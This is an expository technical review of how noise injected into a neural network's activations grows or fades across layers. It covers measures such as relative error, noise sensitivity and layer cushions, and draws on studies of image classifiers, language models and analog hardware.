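# How noise travels through a neural network's features, on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

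## What is measured when noise is added to a layer?

A neural network is a mathematical function that chains together many simpler functions, its layers. A typical layer takes a vector (an ordered list of numbers), multiplies it by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear operation to the result. A common choice, the ReLU, sets every negative number to zero. The weights come from training, in which an algorithm adjusts them step by step until the network does well on a large collection of examples. An image classifier starts from pixel values and ends with one number per class. A language model starts from a sequence of tokens (words and word fragments) and ends with one number for every token that could come next. In its simplest form the chain in Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, is

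z_t = h_t(z_{t−1}), with z_0 = x,

where x is the input and h_t is layer t. The entries of the last vector are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the sum. One run through all the layers is a forward pass.

A layer's activation is the vector it produces for one input. Layers near the input are called shallow, and layers near the output are called deep. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as an edge at a certain angle or the language of a sentence. Researchers read features from a single coordinate of the activation (a unit), from a direction in the space of activations, or from the whole activation. Most of the noise experiments below compare whole activations, because that doesn't require knowing in advance which features are present. But these comparisons can miss the loss of a feature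 that accounts for very little of the vector's length, since a small change to the whole activation can erase it.

If adding a random vector at a shallow layer barely changes the deep layers, the layers in between have damped it. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) sought to explain why networks with more parameters than training examples still do well on new data. They argued that a network that damps noise also damps the errors introduced by compression, so a network with far fewer effective parameters could do nearly the same job.

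### The basic experiment

Arora and colleagues used the image classifier VGG-19, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Run the input through the network as usual and store the activation xⁱ at some layer i and the activation xʲ at a deeper layer j.
2. Draw a random Gaussian vector η and scale it to 10 percent of the length of xⁱ.
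3. Put xⁱ + η in the place of xⁱ and run the remaining layers.
4. Compare the new activation at layer j, written x̂ʲ, with the stored xʲ.

The weights stay fixed, so any difference at layer j comes from η alone. Arora and colleagues injected noise at different layers and measured the disturbance at higher layers, where it faded quickly.

The effect of noise with a given standard deviation depends on the scale of a model's activations. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, used a fixed standard deviation instead of a share of the activation's length, and added the noise in every layer at the tokens of one sentence. Llama3.1-8B stopped answering easy questions reliably once the standard deviation passed 0.010, while noise of up to 0.10 had no visible effect on Qwen3-32B's answers. This is not evidence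 that Qwen is ten times as robust, since the two models' activations may differ in scale.

### The residual stream

Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, are not a plain chain. In the account of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, every layer adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, with one such vector for each token position. The stream begins as the token's embedding (the vector that stands for that token), and at any depth it equals the embedding plus the output of all earlier layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Written out for the usual modern design, as in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), the layer is

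a_l = SelfAttention_l(Norm(h_l))

m_l = MLP_l(Norm(h_l + a_l))

h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l

where h_l is the residual stream and Norm rescales each position's vector to a roughly standard length.

Noise in a plain chain can move forward only through the next weight matrix, but in a residual stream the term h_l also carries it forward unchanged until some layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw only hints that some units and attention heads remove earlier contributions in this way.

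In an interim research report, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran the basic experiment on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. They took ten-token snippets of web text, disturbed the stream near the start of the network at the last position only, and measured the resulting changes in activations near the end and in the output probabilities. They used two kinds of disturbance. "Straight" perturbation adds a multiple of a direction, which usually also makes the vector slightly longer. "Sphere" perturbation turns the vector while keeping its length constant, so its size is measured as an angle.

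### How large is the change?

The most direct measure is the relative error, the length of the change divided by the length of the unperturbed activation:

‖x̂ʲ − xʲ‖ / ‖xʲ‖

Suppose an activation of length 10 receives noise of length 1, a relative error of 10 percent. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random vector is nearly orthogonal to any given vector, so the noise turns the activation by about 5.7 degrees. Some layers later, the undisturbed activation has length 8 and the change caused by the noise has length 0.4. The relative error is now 5 percent, and the angle is about 2.9 degrees if the change is again orthogonal. The change has also shrunk in absolute terms, from 1 to 0.4.

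Relative error can fall with depth even if no layer removes noise, because the residual stream gets longer. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains this growth with a short calculation. If L layers each add an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared length of the sum is L, so the length is about √L. If the first contribution has noise of length 0.1, its relative error is 10 percent. After 100 layers the stream has length about 10, so the same noise gives a relative error of about 1 percent. Real contributions are not independent, and *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that the stream grows even faster when a layer's output correlates positively with the stream it came from. This dilution still affects later layers, because they receive the stream after rescaling and the noise makes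 up a smaller part of their input. But a falling curve of relative error cannot distinguish dilution from filtering, so absolute lengths must be reported with it.

Noise sensitivity, which Arora and colleagues introduced, turns the relative error into an average over noise. For a map M (one layer, or several in a row) at an activation x it is

ψ(M, x) = E ‖M(x + η‖x‖) − M(x)‖² / ‖M(x)‖²

where E is the expected value over random draws of η. The factor ‖x‖ scales the noise to its input. The number has no natural zero point for "no filtering": with standard Gaussian noise in d dimensions, a layer that merely copies its input has sensitivity d, because the noise vector is then about √d times as long as the activation. Only comparisons under the same noise mean anything.

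Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between x̂ʲ and xʲ, measures direction and ignores length. A change along the activation itself that gives a relative error of 10 percent leaves the cosine at exactly 1. Ignoring length is often sensible for transformers, because normalization keeps residual-stream activations close to the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, where they differ almost entirely in direction (*Characterizing stable regions*, 2024). However, cosine similarity does not show which features the change in direction has affected. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) tests whether hidden activations can predict if a language model will still give the right answer after its prompt is damaged. The cosine between damaged and clean activations was a good predictor in small attention-only transformers, but in pretrained models, linear classifiers given the whole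 activation found information that the cosine lacked.

A few coordinates with very large values can dominate any measure of how noise changes a layer's activations. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used centered kernel alignment, a similarity score for whole sets of activations, to compare GPT-2's clean and disturbed activations. They removed the five highest-variance coordinates before computing the score.

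### Large compared with what?

Relative error divides the size of the change by the length of the activation. This can be misleading because activations in one layer often share a large component that is the same for every input and carries no information about any of them. In the earlier example, an activation of length 8 changed by 0.4, which is a relative error of 5 percent no matter how far apart the activations of different inputs lie. The change is trivial if the activations of two different inputs typically lie 8 apart, but if they lie 0.5 apart, the noise has moved the activation almost as far as a different picture would have.

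Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, therefore divide by the normal spread between inputs:

G_f = E ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖² / E ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖²

Here f is the function under study, η is random noise on the image, and x₁ and x₂ are two images from the test set. In the example, G_f is 0.16/64 = 0.0025 with the wide spread and 0.16/0.25 = 0.64 with the narrow one. A value near 1 means that noise changes the output of f about as much as swapping the input does. Petrini and colleagues mostly applied the ratio to a network's output. Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) also computed it layer by layer in *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*. The weakness of G_f is that it depends on the test set. More varied images enlarge the denominator, so the network looks more stable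 even though its weights are the same.

### Slopes and outputs

For very small noise there is no need to draw random vectors at all. The Jacobian J is the matrix of partial derivatives that gives the change in one layer for a tiny change in an earlier one. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, show how it relates to noise. If every coordinate of the noise Δx is independent with variance ε, then

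E ‖f(x + Δx) − f(x)‖² ≈ E ‖J Δx‖² = ε ‖J‖_F²

where ‖J‖_F², the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squares of all entries. The cross terms vanish because different coordinates of the noise are uncorrelated. In the running example, let the activation have 100 coordinates. Noise of length 1 then has a variance of 0.01 per coordinate, and if the local approximation holds, a later change of length 0.4 corresponds to ‖J‖_F² = 0.16/0.01 = 16. A stack of layers that copied its input would have 100.

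The Jacobian is a slope at one point, so its predictions hold only near that point. To test how near, Garg and Beck moved the clean activation toward the damaged one and compared the true change in the output with the first-order prediction. At a quarter of the distance, the prediction was close for all examples. Over the full distance, it stayed fairly good where the model still answered correctly, but the errors were about eight times as large where the damage made the model fail.

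At the output, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which compares the clean probabilities p with the disturbed probabilities q and is zero when they agree. It captures changes that affect the next-token prediction but misses internal changes that have not yet reached it. The divergence also has to be compared with a fair baseline. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) studied sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break an activation into a few features and rebuild it. The errors in the rebuilt activations had seemed to disturb GPT-2's output far more than random vectors of the same size. Compared with better-chosen random directions, their effect was no longer pathologically large. Heimersheim later became less confident in part of his own earlier report for the same reason.

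Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is the coarsest measure because it changes only when the model's top answer changes. Fornasiere and colleagues found a range of noise strengths in which Qwen3-32B kept answering easy comprehension questions with at least 95 percent accuracy. In the same range, the model could identify which of two sentences carried the noise, at best with no mistakes, so the noise had clearly reached the deep layers. Output measures can also move in opposite directions. When Chan and colleagues raised the share of randomly replaced characters from 30 to 50 percent, the distance between GPT-2's generated text and the clean version rose from 0.88 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the negative log-likelihood, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability, fell from 7.2 to 6.7.

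### Random, natural and worst-case perturbations

Everything so far concerns random noise, which is independent of both the input and the network. Natural corruption is damage that occurs in real inputs, such as blur in a photograph or typing errors in a text. A worst-case, or adversarial, perturbation is found by searching. One common version is the shortest vector r for which the classifier assigns x and x + r to different classes.

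Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues stress that most networks give the same answer under very large random noise, yet virtually any image has some tiny perturbation that changes the answer. Geometry explains much of this difference. Suppose the nearest decision boundary is a flat surface at distance m. An adversarial perturbation moves straight towards the boundary, so it needs length m to reach it. A random vector of length r typically moves only about r/√d in that direction, where d is the number of coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so random noise must be about 55 times as long as the adversarial perturbation to reach the boundary.

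Adding random noise to a layer measures how much the layer typically amplifies noise, which can be far less than the worst case. Suppose a layer with 100 inputs stretches one direction tenfold and shrinks the other 99 to a tenth. Random noise keeps about the same length (the root-mean-square factor is 1.005), but an adversary who knows the weights can choose noise along the stretched direction and amplify it tenfold. Older theory multiplied the worst factors of all layers together, which Arora and colleagues criticized as far too pessimistic for typical noise. Conversely, low amplification of random noise doesn't show that a network can resist an attacker.

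Natural corruption differs from both random noise and adversarial attack. Blur, for example, changes neighbouring pixels together, so it is concentrated in certain directions, but those directions aren't chosen to fool the network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, have the clearest evidence that robustness to natural corruption need not carry over to adversarial attack. During training they penalized class selectivity, the degree to which a single unit responds to one class above the rest. For a ResNet18 classifier, mean accuracy on corrupted images rose from 13.5 to 17 percent, with gains on all 15 types of corruption. The same penalty made networks more vulnerable to adversarial attack.

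Sensitivity to random noise is not always a defect. Petrini and colleagues found that larger training sets consistently made image classifiers more sensitive to it, while stability to small smooth deformations of the image rose or fell depending on the network and the dataset. Low test error was associated with stability to deformations relative to noise, measured by D_f/G_f, where D_f is the same ratio as G_f with a deformation in place of the noise.

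A small Gaussian vector cannot be added to a word, so Chan and colleagues replaced tokens instead, either at random or using the model's gradients. At the same positions, the gradient-guided replacements did more damage in all six models tested. Typing errors are harder to study layer by layer because they can change how the text splits into tokens, leaving no matching positions at which to compare activations.

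### Four ways to be unfamiliar

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data, even if the network never saw it in training. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another source. OOD inputs can differ greatly from one another, so a result for one kind may not hold for another.

| What is new | What stays familiar | Example for a network trained on CIFAR-10 |
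|---|---|---|
| The classes | Resolution, framing, style of photograph | Tulips and lamps from CIFAR-100, a sister dataset |
| The whole dataset | Little beyond the image format | House numbers cropped from street photographs |
| A corruption | The classes and the underlying images | CIFAR-10 test images with blur or fog |
| The activation itself | Possibly its average length or statistics | A random vector in place of a layer's activation |

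A drop in noise resistance for tulips and lamps is probably due to the new classes, since nearly everything else has stayed the same. A drop for house numbers could come from the classes, the backgrounds or the style of the images, and the experiment alone cannot separate these causes. Some inputs don't fit neatly into any row. For example, Novak and colleagues measured sensitivity along paths that pass through three handwritten digits, and the inputs between those digits are pixel-by-pixel blends rather than real handwriting.

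Artificial activations are the oddest case because they need not come from any input. Heimersheim and Mendel drew theirs from a normal distribution. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes more realistic ones, built from the features of a sparse autoencoder. Even these lacked the activation plateaus that surround real activations, which are regions where small changes hardly affect the output.

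Adding noise also produces artificial activations, since generally no input produces the vector xⁱ + η. The result is still close to a real activation when the noise is 10 percent of the activation's length, but when the noise is as long as the activation, the experiment tests how the deeper layers respond to something they never received in training.

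## Does noise grow or fade on its way through the layers?

Noise can grow or fade as it passes through the layers, depending on the weights. In a network with random weights, one number per layer determines which happens. In trained image classifiers, the relative error can fall steeply with depth, yet in some experiments noise does more damage the earlier it enters. Here, "feature" means a layer's whole activation, and the inputs come from the same source as the training data.

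### Networks with random weights

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, so we can calculate what happens to noise on average. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) did this calculation in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* for very wide networks in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. They drew each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of units in the previous layer. Each bias, a constant added to a unit's input, had variance σ_b². Dividing by N keeps a unit's typical input the same size however wide the layers are.

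With tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, the length of the activation soon stops changing, often within four layers. From then on, the squared length of a small random perturbation changes by the same average factor at every layer:

χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²]

Here φ′ is the slope of the nonlinear function, q* is the mean squared input to a unit once the lengths have settled, and z is a standard normal random number. The weights multiply the squared length of the perturbation by σ_w² on average, and the nonlinear function multiplies it by its average squared slope.

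Noise grows when χ₁ is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Suppose noise starts at 1 percent of the activation's length. With χ₁ = 1.2 it grows to about 6.2 percent after 20 layers, and with χ₁ = 0.8 it shrinks to about 0.11 percent. Poole and colleagues call the region where χ₁ is below 1 the ordered phase and the region where it is above 1 the chaotic phase.

A network in the ordered phase can't filter out noise selectively, because the same factor shrinks every small difference between inputs. Any two inputs converge as they pass through the layers, so the network erases the difference between a cat and a truck along with the noise. In the chaotic phase, even nearly identical inputs drift apart.

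Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, used χ₁ to calculate how many layers a small difference between inputs survives. In the ordered phase, the squared distance between two nearby inputs falls to about a third (1/e) of its value every ξ layers, where ξ = −1/ln χ₁. This depth is 4.5 layers for χ₁ = 0.8, about 100 for χ₁ = 0.99, and infinite at the threshold. When they trained networks of different depths on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, training worked only if the network was not much deeper than ξ. This is because χ₁ also governs the error signals that pass backwards through the layers during training, which vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. A very deep plain network therefore has to start close to the threshold, where noise neither grows nor fades much. If it strongly damps noise later on, training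 probably caused the damping.

Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, also found growth, using a different method. They passed a curve of inputs, such as an arc between two images, through a network with random weights and measured the curve's length at each layer. If the weights are large enough, the expected length grows exponentially with depth. The same argument applies from any layer onward, so a perturbation at that layer grows exponentially with the number of layers remaining. Growth is faster when σ_w is larger. A convolutional network with the common setting σ_w² = 2 was not in the growth regime at the start of training.

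### When the signal grows as well

Tanh holds the activation's length steady, so absolute and relative growth coincide. A ReLU has no ceiling, so the activation can grow along with the noise. In a random ReLU network without biases, the weights multiply the squared length of both by σ_w² on average. The ReLU then removes half of each, because about half the units receive a negative input. Each layer therefore multiplies both squared lengths by σ_w²/2. If σ_w² = 4, the noise and the activation are both 32 times as long after ten layers, and for small noise the relative error stays the same. Biases lengthen the activation without lengthening the noise, so they can reduce the relative error slightly.

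Information can be lost even when the relative error stays constant. For a ReLU network with σ_w² = 2 and no biases, Poole and colleagues' formula for the angle between two inputs gives an initially orthogonal pair a cosine of about 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. The activations of different inputs become more similar while the noise stays the same fraction of their length, so the noise grows relative to the differences between them.

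Labatie (2018), in *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks*, therefore divided the noise by the variation between inputs, as the ratio G_f does, and then divided the result by the same ratio at the network's input. A value above 1 means the network amplifies noise. In plain random networks, these factors multiply from layer to layer, so a deep enough network fails in one of two ways. Either the noise grows exponentially relative to the signal and swamps it, or the signal collapses towards a point or a line and inputs become hard to tell apart in the deeper layers. Batch normalization rescales each unit to a standard mean and variance over a batch of inputs. It does not prevent these failures alone, but it does when combined with residual connections, because the noise ratio then grows only as a power of depth.

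### Why trained weights can damp noise

Trained weights, unlike random ones, have a particular relation to the activations they receive, and Arora and colleagues use this to explain damping. The VGG-19 in which injected noise of 10 percent faded so quickly had been trained to 92.45 percent validation accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Their analysis begins with a single weight matrix M and asks for its noise sensitivity, the expected squared relative error of the output. It has an exact value:

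ψ(M, x) = ‖M‖_F² ‖x‖² / ‖Mx‖²

Because M is linear, the noise ‖x‖η changes the output by exactly ‖x‖Mη. The expected squared length of Mη is ‖M‖_F², by the same calculation as for the Jacobian, with a variance of 1 per coordinate. The change therefore has an expected squared length of ‖x‖² ‖M‖_F², and dividing by ‖Mx‖² gives the formula.

Noise spreads over all directions, and ‖M‖_F² adds up how strongly M stretches each of them. The activation x points in only one direction, so the sensitivity is low when M stretches x far more than it stretches most other directions.

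Take M = diag(10, 1, 1, 1), which multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the other three alone, and let x be a vector of length 1 along the first axis. Then ‖M‖_F² = 103 and ‖Mx‖² = 100, so ψ = 1.03. This seems to say that the noise comes out slightly longer than the signal, and for the noise in the formula that is true. But in four dimensions that noise is about twice as long as the activation, so for noise of 10 percent, ψ has to be multiplied by 0.01/4:

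√(1.03 × 0.01/4) ≈ 0.051

Noise that enters at 10 percent leaves at about 5.1 percent. *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (Morwani, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2020) builds this correction into its measure by scaling the noise to the number of dimensions. A layer that copies its input then scores 1 on average at any width, and M scores 0.26.

In the same example, the noise grows in absolute terms but shrinks relative to the signal. It becomes about five times as long, from 0.1 to 0.51, while the signal becomes ten times as long. M stretches the noise along the first axis exactly as much as it stretches x, so that part of the noise is 5 percent of the signal both before and after M. The relative noise falls only because M leaves the other three directions unstretched. With 99 unstretched directions instead of three, 10 percent noise would fall to 1.4 percent.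 This damping depends on x lying along the stretched direction, and an unfamiliar input may not lie along it.

### Cushions

The layer cushion extends this idea to a training set S. For layer i, with weight matrix Aⁱ, it is the largest number μ_i such that

μ_i ‖Aⁱ‖_F ‖φ(xⁱ⁻¹)‖ ≤ ‖Aⁱ φ(xⁱ⁻¹)‖ for every x in S

where φ is the ReLU and xⁱ⁻¹ is the previous layer's vector before the ReLU. A large cushion means that the weights pass on real activations strongly compared with random noise. In fact 1/μ_i² is the noise sensitivity of the weight matrix for the training input on which it is worst. The matrix M has a cushion of 0.985 for the x of the example. A layer that copies its input has a cushion of 0.5 in four dimensions and about 0.03 in a thousand, so a small cushion in a wide layer is not a sign of amplification.

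The interlayer cushion covers a stack of layers from i to j. It replaces the weight matrix with the Jacobian J of the whole stack:

μ_{i,j} ‖J‖_F ‖xⁱ‖ ≤ ‖J xⁱ‖ for every x in S

This works because a ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay active. Without biases, J xⁱ is the activation at layer j, and the proof for a single matrix also applies to the network when the noise is infinitesimal. Larger noise switches some units on and others off. To cover that case, Arora and colleagues defined a quantity called interlayer smoothness, which limits how far the network departs from its linear approximation. They measured it in the trained VGG-19 and found the departure small enough for their purpose.

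### Is the damping learned?

If damping came from the architecture alone, a network with random weights should show it too. Arora and colleagues compared the VGG-19 with a randomly initialized copy. Training sharply raised the layer cushions, especially from layer 8 upwards, while the other quantities mostly kept their favourable initial values. Training therefore mainly adds alignment between the activations and the weights of the next layer.

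Training labels matter as well. Arora and colleagues trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, once on CIFAR-10 with its true labels and once with the labels shuffled at random. Both networks reached 100 percent accuracy on their training images, but on validation images the first scored 77.22 percent and the second 9.86 percent, about what guessing would give. The network with true labels had larger layer cushions, and its ReLUs removed less of the activation's length. So fitting a training set doesn't by itself produce the same alignment. However, the comparison covers only one pair of networks, and their cushions are only indirect evidence of how injected noise fades.

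Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, varied the share of random labels more finely. They ran trained networks repeatedly on the same image, adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ after every activation function, and counted how often the network predicted each class. An image's "escape noise" is the smallest σ at which the network predicts the image's usual class in no more than half of the runs. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, average escape noise fell steadily as the share of random labels rose, and other combinations of network and dataset showed the same trend. Adding noise to the input image or the weights instead produced no consistent trend.

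The result fits the view that damping is learned, but it doesn't measure damping. A network trained on random labels has to give different answers to images that look alike, so its decision boundaries may simply run closer to each activation. The same σ is also a larger relative disturbance in a network with shorter activation vectors. Ren and colleagues did show that escape noise isn't just another measure of confidence, because it stayed nearly constant during training while the network's confidence kept rising.

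Very large noise behaves differently, and we can learn little about it from how a network damps small noise. Ren and colleagues show that, under noise of scale σ, the activation of a ReLU network splits into σv, where v depends on the noise and the weights but not on the input, and a remainder whose size has a limit that does not depend on σ. As σ grows, σv comes to determine the prediction, so the spread of predictions depends only on the network. An attacker can put a backdoor in a convolutional network by training it to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger appears. In such networks, most of the predictions under very large noise fall on the attacker's chosen class.

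If networks that generalize better also damp noise better, noise stability should predict test error. Morwani and colleagues tested this in a 2020 competition, where entrants had to predict the test performance of trained networks from their weights and training data. The link appeared in some settings but was nearly absent in others. A layer-by-layer measure of noise stability scored 6.51 on the hidden tasks, ahead of 4.01 for their next best measure, and took fifth place. On one of those tasks it scored only 0.67, and a version that compared only the network's input and output scored 5.77.

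Networks can learn to resist noise when they are trained with it. In *Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning*, Kolesnikov and Semenova (2025) trained a small digit classifier with one hidden layer of 20 units. They added noise of intensity D, which has a variance of 2D in each unit. A network trained with independent noise of D = 0.1 in each unit scored close to 90 percent when tested without noise, about the same as a network trained without noise. At higher levels of test noise, the network trained with noise was the more accurate of the two.

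The effect was strongest for correlated noise, which adds the same random number to every unit of a layer. Networks trained with it became practically immune, even to stronger noise than they were trained with. Correlated noise is easy to cancel because a number shared by all of a unit's inputs drops out if the weights leading into that unit add up to zero. Independent noise can't be completely removed this way. In another paper, *Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks* (2025), Kolesnikov and Semenova found that the build-up of correlated additive noise depends on the mean of the following weight matrix, while the build-up of independent noise depends on the mean of the squared weights.

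Training can also have the opposite effect. Raghu and colleagues followed an arc between two CIFAR-10 images through a convolutional network without batch normalization as it trained. The arc came to lengthen exponentially with depth, except at the pooling layers and the final layer. In a network with batch normalization, the normalizing layers shortened it again. But arc length is an absolute measure, and the arc connects two different images, so part of its growth may come from the network separating them, as a classifier should.

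### Experiments in which early noise does more damage

A series of studies on analog hardware reaches a less comfortable result. In such hardware lasers or electronic components play the part of units, and every component adds noise of its own. Semenova, Larger and Brunner (2021), in *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks*, calculated how this noise builds up. For independent noise, a layer passes on the variance it receives multiplied by roughly

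g = N × (mean squared weight) × (mean squared slope of the activation function)

This is χ₁ again, with the measured weights of a trained network in place of σ_w². Every layer also adds noise of its own, so the total can grow with depth even when each layer damps the noise it receives. For example, if each layer passes on half the incoming variance and adds one unit, the total variance is 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and so on towards 2.

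Semenova and colleagues found that noise generally levels off in this way. In a network of up to 12 layers with uniform weights, the variance stayed about the same from layer to layer when the activation function's steepest slope was 1. When the steepest slope was 1.5, the variance rose at first and then leveled off, because an S-shaped function can pass on only a limited amount of noise. Their formulas also matched simulations of trained networks that classified digits or clothing or predicted a chaotic time series.

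In *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026) added noise to one hidden layer at a time in networks that classified MNIST digits. The networks used the sigmoid activation function, an S-shaped curve with outputs between 0 and 1. Noise added after the activation function reduced accuracy most in the first hidden layer and least in the last. At face value, this is the opposite of what we would expect if the layers damped noise, since early noise passes through more layers.

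| Study | Size of the noise | Where it enters | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | 10 percent of the input's length | One layer at a time | Relative error at deeper layers |
| Semenova and colleagues | Fixed variance | Every hidden layer | Variance and signal-to-noise ratio |
| Maksimov and colleagues | Fixed variance | One layer at a time | Accuracy |
| Raghu and colleagues | Fixed size, added to weights | One layer at a time | Accuracy |

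Maksimov and colleagues attribute their result to growing noise. They multiply the number of units by the mean squared weight and get values well above 1 for every matrix after the first hidden layer. These range from 13 to 24 in a network with three hidden layers of 20 units, and from 5 to 9 in one with layers of 350, 250 and 200. This product leaves out the slope, which the 2021 formula includes. A sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so its square is at most 1/16. With that correction, the factors between the hidden layers are at most 0.83 and 1.06 in the small network, and at most 0.56 and 0.32 in the large one. By the 2021 formula, early noise in the large network loses most of its variance before it reaches the last hidden layer, yet it reduces accuracy more than noise added directly to that layer. The formula treats noise as independent across units, which is no longer true once the noise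 has passed through a weight matrix. The true factors may therefore be larger, but growing variance is still a doubtful explanation.

### What could explain the difference?

Maksimov and colleagues tested hidden layers from 10 to 350 units and found the same order at every width. Wider networks were more robust overall, as one would expect if the next layer averages over more noisy units.

Noise at every layer doesn't explain the 2026 result either, because that study added noise to only one layer at a time. It does explain the build-up in the 2021 study, and that build-up is compatible with damping. Schoenholz and colleagues found a similar effect with dropout, which switches off random units in every layer. Two runs of the same input with different units switched off never become identical, however deep the network, because each layer adds new differences.

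The scale of the noise matters more. A sigmoid layer's outputs are at most 1, so noise of intensity D causes a relative error of at least about √(2D). In the network with one hidden layer, accuracy barely changed for D up to 0.01, where the noise is at least 14 percent of the activation's length. Accuracy fell to 31.6 percent at D = 1, where the noise is longer than the activation. Arora and colleagues' 10 percent noise is in the range this network tolerates well, so the two groups mostly studied different strengths of noise.

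Keeping the noise at a fixed absolute size can also make it more harmful in early layers. In the matrix example, noise of length 0.1 added before M is 5 percent of the signal along the first axis. Noise of the same length added after M is only 0.5 percent, because the signal is now ten times as long. The early noise is therefore ten times as harmful along that axis, even though the layer halves the relative error. Sigmoid outputs cannot grow like this, but the differences between digits may well grow from layer to layer, and a fixed amount of noise would then matter less in the later layers.

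The effect of noise also depends on the outcome measured, even if the noise is always 10 percent of the activation's length. Suppose a classifier reads only the first coordinate of M's output. Noise added before M causes a relative error of 5.1 percent in that output, and noise added after M causes 10 percent, but both amount to 5 percent along the coordinate the classifier reads. The noise that has passed through M is smaller overall, but nearly all of it lies in the direction that decides the answer. A falling relative error therefore doesn't guarantee that early noise harms accuracy less.

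Which layers seem most sensitive to noise can depend heavily on the outcome measured. Ren and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 and recorded how widely the predictions scattered over the classes. Predictions scattered more when the noise was in deep layers, which the researchers interpreted as greater sensitivity there. But scatter does not measure accuracy, since a network that always gives the same wrong answer has no scatter. The result therefore does not contradict the finding that noise in early layers reduces accuracy more.

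Raghu and colleagues' experiment with trained weights fits the same pattern. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, adding noise of size 0.25 to the first layer's weights lowered accuracy by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, while adding the same amount to the fifth layer's weights lowered it by barely 0.02. This experiment also used noise of a fixed size and measured its effect on accuracy.

Even in the sigmoid networks, the order of the layers can depend on where the noise is added. When Maksimov and colleagues added it before the activation function instead of after, the sigmoid flattened much of the noise and accuracy was far higher. The order of the layers also changed for additive noise in the network with three layers of 20 units.

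Differences in noise scale and in the outcome measured could together explain the conflict, but no experiment described here varies them separately. A direct test would add noise at 10 percent of the activation's length to the sigmoid networks, one layer at a time, and record both the relative error at every later layer and the final accuracy.

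## Which layers filter noise and which are easily disturbed?

Damaging the first layer usually does the most harm, in both image classifiers and language models. For the other layers, results depend on what the experimenter disturbs, because a layer that still works without its trained weights may be sensitive to noise in its input. In this section, "feature" means a layer's whole activation, except in one measurement on ResNet-18, where it means the output of a single unit.

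| Method | What changes | What a large effect means |
|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | The activation that enters a layer | The remaining layers don't absorb the noise |
| Resetting | One layer's weights | The network needs what this layer learned |
| Deletion or swapping | A layer's presence or position | Later layers need its output, or need it at that point |
| Partial retraining | The weights of a group of layers | Robustness depends on how that group was trained |

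Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, show that such methods can give very different results. They gave language models text with typing errors and similar faults, then tested how far each layer's activation moved from its clean value, whether restoring the clean activation recovered the prediction, and whether a small added module could repair the damage. In the two models that met their criterion for the restoration test, the first two measures correlated at −0.72 to −0.88. Restoring activations therefore tended to help least in the layers where they had moved most, so the size of the disturbance in a layer can be a poor guide to the harm it does there.

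### Replacing a layer's weights

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, trained image classifiers and then replaced the weights of one layer at a time, without retraining. They either restored the layer's weights to their values before training (re-initialization) or drew new random weights from the same distribution (re-randomization). They called a layer "critical" if the replacement ruined the network's performance and "ambient" if it made almost no difference.

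Their simplest network had three hidden layers of 256 units and classified MNIST digits. Replacing any one layer's trained weights with new random ones reduced accuracy to chance. When a layer was instead reset to the random weights it had before training, only the first layer was critical. Both sets of weights are equally random, so the difference probably arises because the other layers had trained alongside the original set. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not explain which layers were critical.

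VGG networks on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern, with critical layers near the input and ambient layers near the output. In ResNets, the critical layers were spread over the whole depth. A ResNet is an image classifier built from residual blocks, each of which adds its result to its input, much as a transformer layer adds to the residual stream. The blocks are grouped into a few stages, and the first block of a stage usually changes the size of the activation, so it can't pass its input on unchanged. These first blocks tended to be critical. Many of the other blocks tolerated even fresh random weights, possibly because the copy of the input that bypasses the block outweighs what the block adds.

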